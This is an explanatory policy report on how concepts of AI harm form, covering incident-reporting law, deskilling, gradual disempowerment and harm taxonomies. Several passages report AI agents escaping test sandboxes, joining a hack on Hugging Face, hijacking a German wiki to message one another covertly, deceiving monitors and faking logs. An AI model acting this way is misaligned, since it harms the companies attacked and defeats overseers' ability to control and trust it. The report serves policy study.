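Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Xinhua reports that the case rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta did not base the case directly on any of the four categories.

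Much of the argument under the first of these is about what OpenAI told the public. According to the complaint, the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes Bonta's claim that OpenAI had in fact developed dangerous models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". A judge could accept all this and find that OpenAI had misled people, without deciding what kind of wrong the break-in itself was.

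Public nuisance comes closer to the danger. It once mainly covered things like blocked roads and foul smells, but lawyers have been extending it for decades. Californian cities and counties used it against makers of lead paint, who settled in 2019 for $305 million. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court refused to broaden it to cover the marketing of opioids. Public nuisance appeals to states partly because they can ask for an order to end a danger before it badly hurts anyone. OpenAI can reply that it has already acted by promising more isolated testing environments and tighter restrictions on internet access. It also told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

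The complaint requests $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, but it is unclear what counts as one violation. If each of the 80 losses of control were a violation, the total would be $400,000. If each of the 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face were one, it would be $3.5 million. Californian courts have sometimes counted each person who received a misleading statement, and the total could then be enormous for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Researchers have the same difficulty in measuring harm by agents. Even the figure of 80 can't be converted into a rate, because OpenAI has not said in how many test runs nothing went wrong.

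Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices. That is an argument about negligence, although the suit's claims have other names.

### Which incidents must a company report?

California already had a reporting law when the agents escaped. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) requires developers of the most powerful models to report any "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. An event counts if it is one of these:

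1. Someone tampers with, steals or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm. Such a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
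4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The break-in injured nobody and did far less than a billion dollars of damage, so only the fourth could apply. Arnold and Llerena examined its parts in July. They were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had simply used every available means to solve the task. The second part was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking but not an attack on a real company. The last part was the hardest to meet, because the link between the break-in and a future catastrophe was remote.

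At a hearing on 10 August, a state official, Jonathan Snow, announced that the hack "did not meet the threshold". METR's report, published later that month, includes evidence of faked logs that makes deception much easier to argue, but the requirement about catastrophic risk would still be an obstacle. This supports Arnold and Llerena's main complaint that a company may have to finish an investigation before anyone can tell whether it had to report. SB 53 also does not define "loss of control" or "deceptive techniques".

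New York and Illinois use the same definition. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments had narrowed some of the categories to incidents that actually result in harm. There is a case for this, because a vague duty would bury a small office in reports, and a spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. But a report needs only a date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. Since reports take so little work, a good many false alarms would be acceptable, so the threshold looks far too high.

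A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom said that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The legislature can always amend the law, but the yearly review it requires covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The review therefore addresses which companies have to report, but not what they report.

Opinions have shifted since the summer. OpenAI wanted to strengthen SB 53, a law it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, believes that his stricter 2024 bill, which Newsom vetoed, would have covered the break-in. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

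The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" more broadly, as one in which an AI system's malfunction directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) calls many of these terms undefined or vague. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which deals with high-risk systems, lists early warning of potentially harmful patterns as one purpose of reporting. But an event counts only after it has caused one of these harms, which limits how early the warning can be.

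A second OpenAI case tested the European rules. In the spring of 2026, agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the takeover. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains that a voluntary code signed by OpenAI allows five days for reporting a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Nothing was stolen from the wiki, and nobody has shown measurable harm, so it was unclear which deadline applied, if either did. OpenAI filed a report, but the Commission would not say when.

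The act's duties on the makers of the most powerful models also begin only when a company places a model on the market, but the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was internal. These incidents were useful to regulators largely because they revealed a danger before it had done much damage, yet both the Californian and the European definitions assume that damage makes an incident important.

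### Losing a skill to a machine

A doctor's skill may decline without any incident. In 2025 Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*. They studied four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting polyps at the end of 2021. Afterwards, doctors used the software for some colonoscopies and not for others, depending on the date. The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after.

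Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards they found one in 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The fall of six percentage points had a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and it persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the nineteen doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

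The doctors may have come to rely on the software and looked less carefully without it, but nobody had randomly assigned the centres to get the software, and other things changed too. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more hurried. Even with the software, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, which is below their old unassisted rate, though the difference could be chance. If lost skill were the only cause, one would expect the software to have made up for it.

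Newer experiments have better controls but were done on learners. In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic reported a randomised trial with 52 mostly junior programmers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use an AI assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they averaged 50 per cent in a test afterwards, against 67 per cent for those who could not. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did much better than those who let it write the code. An earlier trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found a similar effect among nearly a thousand Turkish school pupils. Pupils who had practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 17 per cent worse in an exam without it than pupils who had never had one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

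These learners failed to acquire a skill, while the Polish doctors may have lost one they had. The usual word, "deskilling", is used for both problems and already had another meaning. Harry Braverman popularized it in 1974 to criticize employers who split skilled work into simple tasks to pay less for it. Some medical educators now call the learners' problem "never-skilling". Psychologists use "cognitive offloading", a neutral term that also covers writing a shopping list.

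Losing a skill is often harmless. Few people can still start a fire without matches, and hardly anyone is worse off. A decline is easier to call a harm when somebody still depends on the skill and the machine may be missing or wrong. In colonoscopy, patients depend on the doctor's skill. Douglas Corley and colleagues found in 2014, from over 300,000 American colonoscopies, that each extra percentage point in a doctor's detection rate was associated with a 3 per cent lower risk that a patient would later develop the cancer the examination should have prevented. If the same relationship held in Poland, a six-point fall in detection rates would mean about a fifth more such cancers (1 ÷ 0.97⁶ ≈ 1.2).

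Patients could still gain overall if the software found enough on the days it was running. Let *b* be the detection rate before the software arrived, *d* the unassisted rate afterwards and *g* the rate with the software. If doctors use it for a share *a* of patients, patients as a whole are better off than before when

a > (b − d) ÷ (g − d)

If the software raised detection to 34.4 per cent, doctors would need to use it for more than half of their patients to make up for the decline in the others. With the 25.3 per cent that the Polish study observed, the formula gives more than 200 per cent, so even using it for every patient would not be enough. The differences between the two periods make that result unreliable, but a hospital with good records could do the calculation itself.

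The formula leaves out the skill needed to check the machine. In a 2014 simulator study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, sixteen airline pilots who were used to automation could still handle the controls well, but had more trouble keeping track of where they were and recognising instrument failures. The year before, American regulators had urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. The AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too much, but no law appears to treat the loss of the skill itself as an injury.

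Human oversight is meant to ensure that someone can catch the machine's mistakes, and a person who has lost the skill to do so can't provide that. The arrangement can still look compliant to officials because a qualified person is in charge. This part of the problem is a conceptual misalignment, since the concept of oversight still applies but no longer serves its purpose.

### Gradual disempowerment

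Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They are concerned with a slow loss of human influence that would not require any AI system to seize power. In outline:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers.
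2. AI systems become able to do more of this work, better or more cheaply.
3. Competition pushes each firm or government to replace people, even if its leaders would prefer not to.
4. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them, and voting and spending become weaker means of control.
5. Losses in one area spread to others. Firms that no longer depend on workers, for example, can lobby for laws that suit them.
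6. People may end up unable to reverse the process.

They compare this with states that live on oil revenue. A government that can fund itself without taxing its citizens has less need to listen to them.

The comparison also suggests an objection, because Norway has a great deal of oil and remains a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found any. Pensioners and shareholders likewise keep a good deal of influence without working. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that pensions and shareholder rights depend on laws, which may not last once the people they protect have no other leverage. That is possible, but the argument then depends heavily on step 4, and the evidence for that step is mostly historical analogy.

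Another objection is that AI could give ordinary people more influence, for instance by reading a planning proposal and drafting a reply for them. If everyone had a capable and loyal AI adviser, people might notice the process and organise against it. But companies and governments would have advisers too, probably better ones. Step 6 seems the weakest, because people have reversed other entrenched practices, though they did so when institutions still needed those people.

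Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from those of labour and capital, but there is no agreed way to do this. Labour's share of American income has been gradually declining since about 2000, well before current AI systems, so a further fall would not show that AI was the cause.

Two of the paper's contributors, David Duvenaud and Douglas, later worked with Mrinank Sharma and others on *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an Anthropic study that used software to classify about 1.5 million individual conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The team looked for conversations with the potential to lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. Severe potential for the first appeared in about one conversation in 1,300, for the second in one in 2,100 and for the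 third in one in 6,000. Milder forms were much more common. Users tended to rate the potentially disempowering conversations more highly than others, so satisfaction scores would not reveal the problem.

The study is a useful start, but it measures people's loss of judgement over their own lives, not society's loss of control over its institutions. Somebody who sends his girlfriend a message that Claude wrote may have given up some of that judgement, yet he has as much influence over Parliament as before. A country could also lose control of its institutions even if all its citizens had sensible conversations with chatbots. The researchers also measured potential harm, since a transcript seldom shows what a user did afterwards.

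No law recognises gradual disempowerment as a harm. European data protection law gives individuals some protection against decisions made entirely by machines, but that right covers only one person and one decision at a time. The problem is partly a gap, and may also be a misalignment, since a country could keep holding elections that no longer controlled much.

### Why diffuse harms resist concepts

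A concept usually starts with cases that people can compare. The women in Ithaca had each lost something and could see that their stories matched. If a million people each lose a little influence, none of them has much of a story to compare. They would also struggle to sue in the United States, where plaintiffs must show a concrete injury. SB 53 excludes such losses by design, because it defines a catastrophe as arising from a single incident. An asbestos law drafted that way would have missed most of the deaths, because they occurred separately.

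Detecting a decline also requires something to compare the present with. The Polish researchers could detect one because the centres had recorded their results before the software arrived. A clinic that opens with the software already installed will have no such record, and its doctors may regard 22 per cent as normal. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described this problem in 1995 as a "shifting baseline", after noticing that each generation of his colleagues took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as the natural level. Nobody recorded a baseline for citizens' influence over institutions, and people disagree about how much influence citizens had in the first place.

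Delay makes both problems worse. A programmer who learned less in her first year may not discover this until a serious fault appears in her fifth, after she has changed jobs and tools. As with asbestos, a company can then reply that the evidence concerns an old product.

### "Systemic risk" in the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act already defines one diffuse kind of danger, "systemic risk". The term came from finance, where it means the risk that one bank's failure will bring down others. In the Act, it means a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the models.

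That definition gives an official little help in deciding whether a particular effect qualifies. In practice, the act starts with the size of the model. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if a company used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it (Sayssa, 2025, *Systemic risk*). California's threshold, which also measures computation rather than harm, is 10²⁶, so a model between the two could fall under the European rules but not the Californian ones.

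The voluntary code of practice came out in July 2025, a year after the act became law. It names four systemic risks that companies must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The European Commission describes its thinking about agents as "only preliminary at this stage". The break-in at Hugging Face fits two of the four risks. Gradual disempowerment is the most systemic of the harms in the ordinary sense of the word, but it fits none of the four neatly. It could come from many modest systems used together, so it need not be specific to the capabilities of the most powerful models.

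In adopting the term early, legislators faced what *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) calls an evidence dilemma: acting too soon may entrench bad policies, while waiting may leave people exposed. A vague term with a code attached lets officials change the details without reopening the act. This arrangement worked tolerably well while the main consequence was paperwork. Since August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, so companies will need to know what the term means. The unit responsible for explaining it has 36 people, according to The Next Web.

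The European Union has already had to fix the definition of another term in the act, "safety component", which helps determine which systems are high-risk. The EU acknowledged in its 2026 amending regulation that the definition was not clear enough.

### Old harms under new names?

A sceptic could accept every fact above and deny that anyone needs a new concept. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords held a mill owner liable when water from his new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The judges reasoned that someone who brings a dangerous thing onto his land must answer for the damage if it escapes. Hugging Face's case looks rather like this one, with a sandbox in place of the reservoir. Workers complained about machines and the loss of skill long before computers, and more than a century ago Max Weber worried about people trapped in systems of administration.

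The sceptic is mostly right about harm by agents. A court could decide the break-in case sensibly under negligence law. Existing law is less effective at prevention, because it generally applies only once there is a victim who knows what happened. The Philadelphia police did not know that their tip had come from a machine until Anthropic told them. That calls for a duty to report incidents, with "incident" defined to include events that did little damage.

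Better records would do more than a new term to address the loss of skill among people who rely on AI. A hospital can compare its doctors' results with and without AI software, and existing medical standards already give it a reason to act on a decline in skill.

Supporters of the idea of gradual disempowerment have not yet agreed on what evidence would count against it. A fall in labour's share of income would seem to support it, but a stable share would not refute it, since people might be losing influence elsewhere. Molina and Rowland's warning about ozone was also a prediction, but measurements in the stratosphere could have proved it wrong.

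## What speeds up the forming of harm concepts

Joseph Farman could tell that Antarctic ozone was falling because British scientists had measured it at the same station since the 1950s, well before anyone worried about CFCs. Most new harms have no such record. Other kinds of preparation might still improve a society's *conceptual readiness*, the extent to which researchers, regulators and the public already have the concepts they need to recognise a harm when it appears. Hardly anyone has tested these preparations by comparing similar harms with and without them, so the evidence is mostly single cases and before-and-after comparisons.

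### Lists of AI harms

A good list of known harms lets people look up an odd case and helps researchers discover when they are using different words for the same problem. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, built such a list at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from existing lists. They searched academic databases for classifications of AI risk, asked the experts behind them what was missing, and followed citations in both directions, which initially gave them 43 documents. They copied out each risk with its page number, then sorted the risks by cause (human or AI, intended or not, before or after deployment) and by subject (seven domains and 24 subdomains). Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, report that the latest version contains 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

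In the 2025 version of the repository, the average document mentioned 8 of the 24 subdomains, and none mentioned more than 19. Only 5 per cent of the documents discussed risks from many AI systems acting together, and 13 per cent of the listed risks arose before deployment. The break-in at Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents in an internal test, so it was a kind of risk that had received little attention. The repository had categories for it more than a year in advance, but there is no sign that they helped anyone prevent the break-in or decide what to call it. Because the repository is compiled from other lists, it also contains only harms that somebody has already described.

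AIAAIC, an independent project that records AI incidents, started from cases instead. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) describe the process in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*. More than 25 volunteers met at least every two weeks from June 2023 and worked through a collection of over 1,500 incidents and issues. They labelled the same incidents separately, compared their answers, and rewrote the definitions where they disagreed. The resulting taxonomy had nine main categories and 69 subcategories, written for the general public. Testing the labels this way is a strength, because incidents can't be counted reliably if people apply the same category differently.

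Nobody has shown that either list shortened a lag. The lists may be most useful for finding harms that researchers discuss but lawmakers ignore. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (MIT AI Risk Repository, 2026) takes a step towards this by matching more than 1,000 governance documents to taxonomies of risks and other topics.

### Records that companies hold

A company can often see a pattern among its customers years before outsiders can, and it may keep its records secret, as the asbestos companies did. Frances Haugen, a Facebook employee, leaked internal research on how Instagram affected teenage girls, and newspapers published it in September 2021. Within about two months a group of state attorneys general announced an investigation, and in 2023 more than forty states sued the company, by then called Meta.

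The leak of the company's studies on Instagram suggests, but doesn't prove, that company records can speed up recognition of a harm. Parents and researchers had already been worried about Instagram for years, and some of the leaked studies were small surveys. But the leak made it much harder for the company to argue that nobody could have known.

For chatbots, the most useful records are the conversations themselves, but so far the companies mostly decide what to release. Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations and OpenAI's estimate of users in crisis are useful, but outsiders can't rerun either with different criteria. Giving researchers the raw conversations would raise serious privacy problems, since people tell chatbots things they would not tell a doctor. A workable compromise might be for outsiders to write the criteria, the company to run the search, and an auditor to read a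 sample. This could help researchers measure a harm sooner, but it would probably do little to speed up naming it, because somebody has to suspect a harm before knowing what to search for.

### Do new harms need new words?

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people need new words to understand AI systems, because these systems sort the world into different categories from ours. If researchers find something inside a model that resembles "sentiment" and call it that, they will tend to assume that it works like human sentiment. An unfamiliar word reminds them that they don't yet know how it works. A new word also has to be general enough to come up often and specific enough to be informative.

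The researchers tested part of the idea by adding invented words to a language model, training only the numbers representing each new word. One word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another produced more varied answers. They also cite earlier work by Kim and others, who extracted strategies from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that long descriptions in existing words are too clumsy to replace a new word, and ask the reader to imagine describing a house every time instead of saying "house". That seems right, but it supports having a short label, which could be an old word with a new use, such as "sycophancy". The experiment also tested whether a model could learn a word, and getting the public to learn one is much harder.

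*AI-trogenic harm* is a new term that has gained little use. In *Iatrogenic to AI-trogenic Harm*, de Kok proposed it for unintentional harm that AI causes in health care, and noted that nobody was using it yet. The term is based on "iatrogenic", the medical word for harm caused by treatment. De Kok's main example is an Optum algorithm that used past spending to predict which patients needed extra care, and so overlooked many seriously ill Black patients. De Kok argues that bias, secrecy and the loss of patients' trust made one another worse in this case, and that people miss this if they treat the three as separate faults.

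The term faces several obstacles:

- *It may not fill a gap.* De Kok argues that "iatrogenic" usually refers to a single act by an identifiable person. A reader commented that the word doesn't imply that anyone is at fault, and de Kok's own reply noted that the social critic Ivan Illich had stretched it to cover whole systems. If so, the old word already covers much of this.
- *It covers too much.* A biased algorithm and a bruise from an unnecessary injection would both count, and they have little in common that a hospital could act on.
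- *Nobody needs it urgently.* The patients Optum's algorithm overlooked could complain of racial bias, which people already understood and the law already forbade.
- *It is hard to say and to guess.* The pun works only for people who know the medical term.

The Ithaca group's phrase had the opposite features, and "deepfake" had most of them. But these explanations are easy to invent after the fact. Nobody keeps a list of the thousands of terms that didn't spread, so we can't say how many clear, useful ones failed too. The meaning of "iatrogenic" is hard to guess, yet doctors have used the word for a century.

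### Reporting systems in aviation and medicine

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low an air traffic controller's clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

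In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator. Pilots, controllers and others report things that went wrong or nearly did. NASA cannot punish anyone, and it removes names before sharing the reports. People who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident. In 1981 Charles Billings and William Cheaney found that more than 70 per cent of some 28,000 reports involved a problem in passing on information. Most of these events had hurt nobody, so accident investigators would never have seen them. The finding helped make poor communication a recognised type of hazard, which airlines began to address with a new kind of crew training. Flying has become far safer since then, but aircraft, radar and training all improved too, so nobody can say how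 much the reports contributed.

Drug regulation offers a better test of speed. A West German company began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957 and withdrew it in November 1961, after it had caused severe malformations in thousands of babies. Governments then set up systems for doctors to report suspected side effects. The United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, in August 1998. By early July 1999, officials had received 15 reports of intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, in vaccinated babies. Officials suspended the vaccine that month, less than a year after licensing it.

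The British heart drug practolol shows the limits of reporting systems. It went on sale in 1970, six years after Britain set up its reporting system, and damaged some patients' eyes, skin and abdominal lining. Doctors reported hardly any eye damage until specialists described the syndrome in medical journals in 1974 and 1975. Hundreds of reports then arrived, many about patients who had been ill for some time.

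The difference was probably that intussusception already had a name and a known normal rate, so a doctor who saw it soon after a vaccination had an obvious reason to report it, whereas dry eyes in a practolol patient looked like an ordinary complaint. Reporting systems therefore seem to speed up recognition most when people already have a category for the injury and lack only the cause. Even then, they miss a great deal. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94 per cent of drug side effects went unreported.

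### Incident databases for AI

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, cites aviation and computer security as its models. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that it added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, compared with 108 in the three months to January, which took its numbering to 1,618. Atherton warns against reading the 37 per cent increase as a trend. At least fifteen of the 148 came from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because Atherton had noticed reports of fake election videos there and searched for earlier ones.

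That is a good way to find out what kinds of harm exist, but not how common they are. The batch also included a 2021 wrongful arrest in the United States involving facial recognition, which shows how long a case can take to enter the record. The database now charts the time between each incident and its first published report.

The method catches some kinds of harm more than others. Atherton's groups included 27 cases of scams and impersonation and 25 of political influence, but only five of economic, employment, pricing and profiling harms. No group covered the loss of skills. Journalists write about events, not gradual changes such as a doctor missing slightly more polyps each year. The database also depends mainly on what is already public, whereas NASA receives reports from pilots who would otherwise have kept quiet. An AI equivalent would need a neutral body to receive reports from engineers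 and some protection for those who send them. It would also need to collect reports of near misses, which the Californian and European reporting laws mostly leave out.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects AI incidents from the news. In early December 2026 it listed about 19,500 "incidents and hazards", twelve times the number in the AI Incident Database. Much of the gap must come from the criteria and the method. The OECD also counts hazards, where harm is plausible but has not happened, and its software writes the reason for each classification. In November, the monitor classified a story about lobbying and policy as a hazard because it involved plausible security risks. A separate category for hazards is useful because near misses should be recorded too. But if it also includes warnings about the future, most of its entries will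 be discussions of risk rather than near misses.

### Broad legal standards

Since 1938 American law has banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce without listing them. A practice is *unfair* if:

1. it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers,
2. consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and
3. benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can use a general standard to act before a harm has its own law. The standard covers practices "likely to cause" harm, so the FTC can also act before anyone is hurt. It has used the standard against companies with careless data security since the early 2000s, though Congress has still not passed a general law on data security. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 relied on similar state laws, so they did not have to wait for a statute on chatbots.

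Officials can act quickly under a standard this broad, but they don't always do so. The FTC, for example, took about a decade to start pursuing dark patterns under that name. Courts also object to vagueness. In 2018 an appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order told the company to have reasonable security without saying what that meant. The standard is also harder to apply to chatbots that upset or isolate people, because the FTC said in 1980 that emotional harm would not ordinarily make a practice unfair.

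Such cases may also fail to develop the concept. If OpenAI settles a claim that it misled parents about safety, nobody will have to decide what counts as a harmful relationship with a chatbot.

### Laws that leave the definitions for later

Legislators can pass a law with a loosely defined term and let officials supply the criteria. Colorado's governor signed the Chatbot Safety Act on 29 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law (2026). One provision requires companies to take "reasonable measures" to stop chatbots from simulating emotional dependence with minors. The act did not require the attorney general to write rules, but he thought they would make companies' duties clearer, according to his *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. His department filed draft rules on 11 August, 74 days after the signing.

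The draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), turns emotional dependence into things that somebody can check. Officials would ask whether a company had tested its safeguards, in realistic scenarios, against a chatbot that:

- encourages a child to withdraw from parents or other trusted adults,
- asks the child to keep their conversations secret,
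- presents itself as the only one who understands the child, or
- expresses loneliness or guilt to stop the child from leaving.

The draft also improves the measure. As in California, companies must report how many times they referred users to crisis services. The draft adds the total number of conversations, which provides a denominator, and information on how accurate the referrals were. Any method for measuring suicidal thoughts must have known sensitivity and specificity. However, these figures would not show how common emotional dependence is, because they concern crises. Conversations are also a poor denominator for dependence, since one lonely teenager may have hundreds of them.

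*Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* (Wilson, 2026) reports that parents thought phrases such as "reasonable measures" left too much to the companies. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, by contrast, complained that a revised October draft went beyond the statute, and that the final text would appear only shortly before companies had to comply on 1 January 2027.

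The Chamber's best example comes from the rules on automated decisions in the same package. As Crenshaw describes it, the draft presumes that a system influenced a decision if the person deciding looked at its output and reached the same result. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer may have reached that result independently. The objection is logically fair, but the company can use its records to rebut the presumption, while a rejected applicant has no records to prove that the system influenced the decision.

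Colorado provides good evidence that officials can write criteria within months, though it is too early to know whether the criteria work. Delegation can also be slow. In November 2020, California voters approved a privacy law that required an agency to write rules on automated decisions, and those rules take effect in January 2027. Before those rules, Zweifel-Keegan writes, the law contained "essentially a placeholder". NPR found technology companies seeking exemptions, which matter so much partly because officials can't restore what a statute leaves out.

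### Forums for people who have been harmed

Long Covid is the clearest recent case of sufferers naming their own condition. In the spring of 2020, doctors expected people with mild Covid-19 to recover within about two weeks. Many stayed ill for longer and found one another online. Elisa Perego, an archaeologist in Italy who was ill herself, used #LongCovid on Twitter on 20 May. The same month, members of an online support group published a survey of 640 patients. World Health Organization officials met patients that August, and the organisation published a clinical definition in October 2021.

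Long Covid went from a hashtag to an official definition in 17 months. The group in Ithaca was about as quick, since the first federal court ruling in favour of a harassed woman came a year after their press release. In both cases, people who had each thought they were just unlucky compared stories and saw a pattern, which is strong evidence that forums can speed up naming. But long Covid had unusual advantages, because millions of people fell ill within a few months and all knew roughly when their illness had started. Its criteria are also still loose, because it has many possible symptoms and no agreed test.

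Forums can be just as quick to name a condition that doesn't exist. In 2002 Mary Leitao, an American mother, used the name "Morgellons" for a condition in which people felt crawling sensations and found fibres in their skin. Thousands of people came to believe they had it. The US Centers for Disease Control studied 115 patients and reported in 2012 that it had found no infection or common cause, and that most of the fibres were cotton. The patients were really suffering. But a forum brings together people who already suspect the same thing, and those who doubt it leave, so somebody outside the forum needs to check the criteria.

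People harmed by chatbots, and their relatives, have begun to organise in a similar way. In 2025 Etienne Brisson, a Canadian, started a support group called the Human Line Project after a relative's crisis.

### Asking people to imagine harms

Researchers have also tried to gather ideas about harms before they occur. In 2022 the research institute Data & Society invited researchers and advocates from around the world to a workshop on neglected harms. Data & Society's *The Social Life of Algorithmic Harms* (2023) describes the workshop as a response to debates about AI that kept returning to surveillance, bias and opacity, partly because developers could most readily see technical solutions to such problems. The workshop led to a series of essays and may have broadened participants' outlook, but there is no sign that it produced a name, a measure or a law that others took up.

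In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2026) used a more structured method. They used a language model to help write 40 short scenarios, each about a type of bias in medical diagnosis or hiring and a person or group it might affect. They gave 251 students an hour's lecture and two scenarios each, then asked them to pick up to two likely harms from a list. For a patient whose diagnosis came from an oversimplified model, for instance, 80 per cent chose damage to health and well-being.

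The exercise produced a table of which biases the students associated with which harms, which a designer could use as a checklist. It could not produce a new harm concept, because the students chose from a fixed list. The researchers also left out harms to society as a whole, the ones that most lack concepts, because they considered them too diffuse to trace to particular design decisions. The students, mostly young and studying technical subjects, were guessing about harms to patients and job applicants instead of reporting harms they had experienced themselves.

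### Does anticipation work at all?

*Horizon scanning* is a systematic search for issues that are still minor but may become important. Since 2009 the ecologist William Sutherland and colleagues have done one every year for nature conservation. Experts propose topics, score them anonymously, discuss them and score them again. Ten years after the first scan, the group reviewed its 15 topics and judged that five had widespread effects, six had moderate effects, one had a small effect and three had not emerged.

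That is a respectable record, but the scanners assessed their own work. The review also doesn't show what they missed, and a scan can have a good hit rate while missing most of what matters. One of the five successes was microplastics, small fragments of plastic in the sea. The biologist Richard Thompson and colleagues had already popularised the word "microplastics" in 2004, so the scanners recognised a concept that others had formed. The United States banned plastic microbeads in many cosmetics in 2015, but nobody has shown that the scan brought the ban forward.

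The history of other harms suggests that a lack of warnings is seldom the main problem. Lucy Deane warned about asbestos and Østergaard about chatbots well before most officials took an interest. Correct warnings are easy to identify in hindsight, but at the time they were mixed in with many others. A scan may be most useful for deciding which warnings deserve a little attention. If about a third of the topics on a list turn out to matter greatly, that justifies collecting data on all of them, but not banning anything.

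### Sudden harms and slow harms

The best way to speed up the forming of a harm concept depends largely on how quickly the harm becomes apparent and whether anyone can recognise a case of it. The ratings in this table are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Accelerator | Evidence that it shortens a lag | Sudden harms | Slow harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential reporting | Good, if a category for the injury exists | Well suited | Poorly suited |
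| Broad legal standards | Good for legal action, weak for concepts | Well suited | Only if someone can show an injury |
| Forums for those affected | Good in a few cases | Well suited | Poorly suited |
| Definitions left to later rules | Mixed | Useful | Useful if officials keep revising them |
| Access to company data | Suggestive | Useful | Useful if the records go back far enough |
| Horizon scanning | Some accurate forecasts, no proven effect on timing | Of little use | Plausible |
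| Taxonomies, workshops, invented words | None yet | Plausible | Plausible |

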